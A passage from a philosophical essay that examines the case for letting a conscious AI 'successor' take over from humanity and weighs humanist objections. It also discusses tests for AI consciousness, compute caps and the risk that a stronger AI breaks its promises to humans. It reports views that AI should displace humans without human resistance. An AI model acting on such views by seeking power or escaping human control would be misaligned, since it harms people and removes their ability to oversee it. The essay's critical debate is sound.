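Susan Schneider, whom Faggella introduces as a consciousness researcher in *Susan Schneider*, designed a test with this in mind with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. They proposed keeping an AI away from human talk about consciousness, then testing whether it could make sense of ideas such as a mind leaving its body. A machine that came up with such ideas unprompted would be hard to dismiss as a mimic. Today's chatbots can't take the test properly because they learn from human writing, which is full of those ideas.

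Another method is to examine how an AI system works internally. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so researchers can check whether an AI has a similar mechanism. The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. The method assumes that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

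The theories behind the checklist are in dispute. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. It recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Some of each theory's predictions held, but others that its supporters had agreed in advance were important failed. If scientists can't yet choose between the theories for human brains, a score based on them is only limited evidence about whether a machine is conscious.

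The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption about computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. If he is right, Faggella's two traits are more closely linked than they seem, because the ability to rewrite its own code would not be enough for a machine to feel anything. It might need autopoiesis in the biologists' original sense.

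Experiments on the models have not so far shown that they feel anything. In Anthropic's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly reported the concept about a fifth of the time, which suggests that it has some unreliable access to its own internal states. A system could have that access without any experience, much as a car can display its own oil pressure, and Lindsey did not present the result as proof of consciousness.

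In January 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published the first results from its Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence under many views of what consciousness is. The evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger.

Autopoiesis is also hard to test, because no finite record can show that a machine will keep discovering new goods. One that has done so for a thousand years might run out in the next century. People could also misjudge consciousness, either by stepping aside for a machine that feels nothing or by failing to recognize that the Explorer is conscious and keeping it in the servitude that Sutton warns about. The second mistake would be a serious wrong, but people could correct it later, whereas they probably could not take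 the galaxy back from the Spreader.

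## The humanist case for keeping humans in charge

Suppose scientists learn to detect consciousness, engineers build the Explorer, and everyone agrees that its existence has more value than all of humanity's. Faggella thinks humans should then let it take over. Humanists disagree. They can accept that better beings than humans are possible and still hold that a successor's value, however great, isn't a sufficient reason for humans to step down.

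Brad Carson made the simplest version of this case at the New York symposium. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he said, according to Vox. Carson served as Under Secretary of the Army and now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Faggella has also interviewed him about competition with China over AGI. Carson implies that people can have the medicines and discoveries AI makes possible without creating a rival for power. His argument works well as long as AI feels nothing, but people would find it much harder to justify calling a conscious machine just a tool.

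In a May 2026 essay for Vox, Sigal Samuel draws on a Jewish teaching she grew up with, that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks successionists have forgotten the second slip. When they ask whether a more valuable species could take our place, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

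However, Samuel does not want to keep people exactly as they are. She agrees with the successionists that humans won't look the same in a million years, and points out that farming has already reshaped our jaws. She therefore finds Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which urges people to "remain profoundly human", an insufficient guide. She takes it to represent a humanism that would use technology to cure disease but never to augment the species.

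### A morality for creatures like us

In Samuel's essay, the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls that older humanism "naive." In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor takes up José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to make themselves, so no fixed list of traits can define them. But she roots morality in a particular form of life, that of social animals with bodies who depend on one another. Courage makes sense for creatures that can be hurt, and promises for creatures that have to rely on each other. A mind that kept a thousand copies of itself might have little use for either. It might have some other code that suited its own life, but calling that code a higher version of ours would be odd.

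This is a good reason to doubt that morality is a ladder with humans partway up. It is less convincing against a successor that also lived among equals and could suffer, since that successor would share much of our form of life.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. Peter Singer and others had attacked the preference for humans as "speciesism", a prejudice comparable to racism. Williams replied that people can have this preference without believing that humans matter most to the universe. He thought the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to one another, and "that's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without any further theory about what makes humans special.

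Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know human history well and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some people might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought the only question left at that point would be which side you are on.

Singer answered that the same question has come up in wars between nations and ethnic groups, where loyalty to one's own side can be badly wrong. He is right that loyalty doesn't excuse everything. But a German who helped the Allies in 1943 was opposing terrible crimes, while the humans whom Faggella asks to step aside may have done nothing wrong and may only have less value than the machine.

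Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, turned this kind of concern into policy proposals in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In an interview for the institute's podcast, he argued that unchecked development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI will almost inevitably lead to human replacement. He worries about these three traits in combination. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits what he calls Tool AI because it is very good at one task and does not act autonomously.

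Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that goes into any one system, at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Koetsier told Faggella that he saw no hope of controlling AI, partly because so much of it is already open source. Aguirre's proposal is more practical than that suggests, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. But programmers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, so governments would need to revise any cap regularly.

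### A trend is not a duty

Faggella often describes the ascent from fish to humans, and critics may suspect him of inferring a duty from it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Evolution is also a poor moral guide. Some animals evolved larger brains, but cave fish lost their eyes and tapeworms lost their guts. John Smart, a futures theorist whom Faggella interviewed in January 2026, thinks intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to nervous systems to digital minds. If Smart is right, succession may be likely, but that would not make it good.

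Faggella has given part of an answer himself. He told Koetsier that he hopes for intelligence beyond ours because it could bring richer experience. On this view, evolution is only evidence that richer experience is possible, so he could drop any suggestion that the universe has a purpose. He would need to claim only that new goods are worth having, as most people accept about new music.

That claim is easier to defend, but it requires less of people. A couple can agree that their child would have a wonderful life and still decide not to have one, and few of their friends would accuse them of wronging the child. Total utilitarians disagree. They think people should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, including that of beings who do not exist yet, and on that view a large enough future good could become a duty. Faggella called the "blooming of ascension" the "great moral good", which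 sounds closer to a duty than to a hope. To show that it is a duty, he would have to defend something like the utilitarians' view, which is far more controversial than the value of music.

Humanists can also infer "ought" from "is". Martínez de Pisón Cavero (2023) argues in *¿El retorno de la falacia naturalista?* that critics of transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology, do this when they rely on a fixed idea of human nature. The fact that humans are in charge today is no better as a moral argument than the fact that fish once had no rivals on land. Williams avoids the problem because he starts from loyalty, which is already a moral attitude.

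### Value to whom?

Samuel's claim that value is always value to someone could mean that nothing is good unless some being can benefit from it. Faggella can agree with this, since he requires a successor to be conscious. The Explorer would be someone, and its discoveries would be good for it.

The claim could also mean that nothing matters unless it is good for humans. Faggella's objection to tying morality to human chromosomes is a good reply to that view, because an octopus's pain is bad for the octopus whether or not any human cares about it.

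Samuel doesn't need that stronger claim, though. She can accept that the Explorer's joys are real and still deny that humans should make way for it. If a woman's neighbour would enjoy her garden more than she does, she still has no duty to give it to him. Faggella could reply that nobody owns the future the way the woman owns her garden, and that people alive today have no right to keep it for their own species. This is reasonable, but the Explorer doesn't own the future either, and its greater enjoyment doesn't settle who should run it.

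Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who created Mathematica, raised a more basic doubt in his interview with Faggella. He argued that ideas such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. If so, nobody could make sense of the claim that a successor has more value than humanity. Faggella might answer that agony would be bad in any mind that felt it, which is plausible. But this answer is least convincing for the goods he cares about most, which no human can imagine, because nobody can say what would make them good.

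### What the strong may do to the weak

Over drinks after the New York symposium, Vox reported, a biologist told Samuel that only a select group of people would make it to the next evolutionary stage. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived at all, because AI had learnt from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Faggella made neither remark, but both show how easily people who rank beings by their capacities can become relaxed about losing those they rank lowest.

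Samuel raised the issue with Richard Sutton, who expects the most intelligent agents to gain power over time. Sutton answered that humans and AI could coexist. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying elsewhere that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession. The two statements are compatible if he hopes for coexistence and accepts the risk of displacement, but people who might be displaced would want to know how large he thinks that risk is.

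Robert Nozick described the underlying problem in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a rule of maximising the total would give it everything. Suppose a successor produces 1,000 units of value from each unit of energy, and humans produce 1. If E is all the available energy and h is the share that humans use, the total value is:

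V = h + 1,000(E − h) = 1,000E − 999h

Every unit of energy that humans use lowers the total, so V is highest when h is zero and the humans are dead.

Faggella has not endorsed any such rule, and he hopes for a friendly ending. But the objection still applies to his view in two ways. When he compares human lawmakers with goldfinches, he uses ability to decide who should rule. And his two requirements, consciousness and autopoiesis, would not stop a successor from treating humans as Nozick's monster would.

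He could answer the objection by separating the question of who is most able from the question of who deserves protection, as people already do. A hospital may choose its best surgeon to run the transplant department, but the surgeon has no better claim to a kidney than a patient who can't read. Faggella could let the most capable mind govern and add a third requirement, that a worthy successor must treat weaker beings well. He would then have to accept that the successor must forgo some new goods for the sake of creatures with much less potentia.

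### Sharing the galaxy

Several of Faggella's own guests picture a future in which many kinds of mind coexist and no single one succeeds humanity. The philosopher Luciano Floridi discussed with him what it means for humanity to share its environment with new digital agents. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google spoke of symbiosis, and Joe Carlsmith, who has written widely on AI risk, appeared in an episode titled "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'". In such a future, humans would not hand over their role to a successor, because they would still be filling it.

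A successor could share with humans and give up very little. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If the successor left humans the Sun and used the energy of all the other stars, h would be about a hundred-billionth of E, and V would fall by about the same fraction. Even someone who cared only about the total would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity.

Faggella has not answered this calculation, but he told Koetsier that he expects a "grand conflict" when something beyond people appears, which is a reason to doubt that the two sides would live in peace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligent AI development, argued in 2024 that humans can't count on a superintelligence to spare them merely because doing so would use few of its resources. He compared this to billionaires, who don't give money to every stranger who asks, even when they would never miss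 it.

These forecasts don't show that replacing humans would be better than living alongside them. If the forecasts are accurate, people have a reason to refuse to build a successor, or to make sure first that it will care about them.

Coexistence wouldn't fully satisfy humanists either. If humans kept the Sun while a greater mind steered the rest of the galaxy, they would survive but no longer be in charge. That outcome is compatible with Faggella's argument but not with Carson's hope that AI will remain just a tool.

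### Protection now or rule for ever

Loyalty to humans can justify protecting people and their descendants from a successor without justifying human rule over every other mind forever. In the same way, parents may save their own child from a fire before they help a stranger's child, and most people would think less of them if they tossed a coin to decide. But they may not keep other children out of school forever so that their own child stays ahead.

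Williams's story of the aliens is about resisting removal, so it supports protecting humans more directly than it supports human rule. If conscious machines outnumbered people a thousand to one and threatened nobody, the story would be no reason to deny them a vote. Bostrom (2024) goes further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggesting that caring only about humans and other creatures from Earth may be objectionable, much as it is selfish for a person to pursue only their own interests. This counts against caring only about humans, but it leaves room for special concern for them, just as a generous person may still look after family first.

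A better humanist argument for keeping power is that the weaker side cannot make the stronger side keep a promise. A successor might treat people kindly for ten thousand years and then change its mind, and people could not stop it. Ruling may be the only reliable protection humans have. This could justify human control for a very long time, but only until someone found an equally good safeguard. Until then, Faggella's claim that new goods are worth having does not answer this argument, because people can want those goods and still refuse to stake their children's lives on a successor's promise.

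Some people who want to keep human values at the core, such as Yoshua Bengio, also allow for an eventual handover of power. Aguirre's interview with the Future of Life Institute covers how people should decide whether they want AGI, and there would be little to decide if the answer always had to be no. If people a thousand years from now freely chose to hand power to a successor, loyalty to them would be a reason to respect their choice.

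Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that people would gladly let steer the future, which fits this well, because people can't gladly accept something that others force on them. But people probably wouldn't all agree. If nine billion people welcomed the Explorer and one billion did not, the majority would have to decide whether it could give away the minority's future along with its own.
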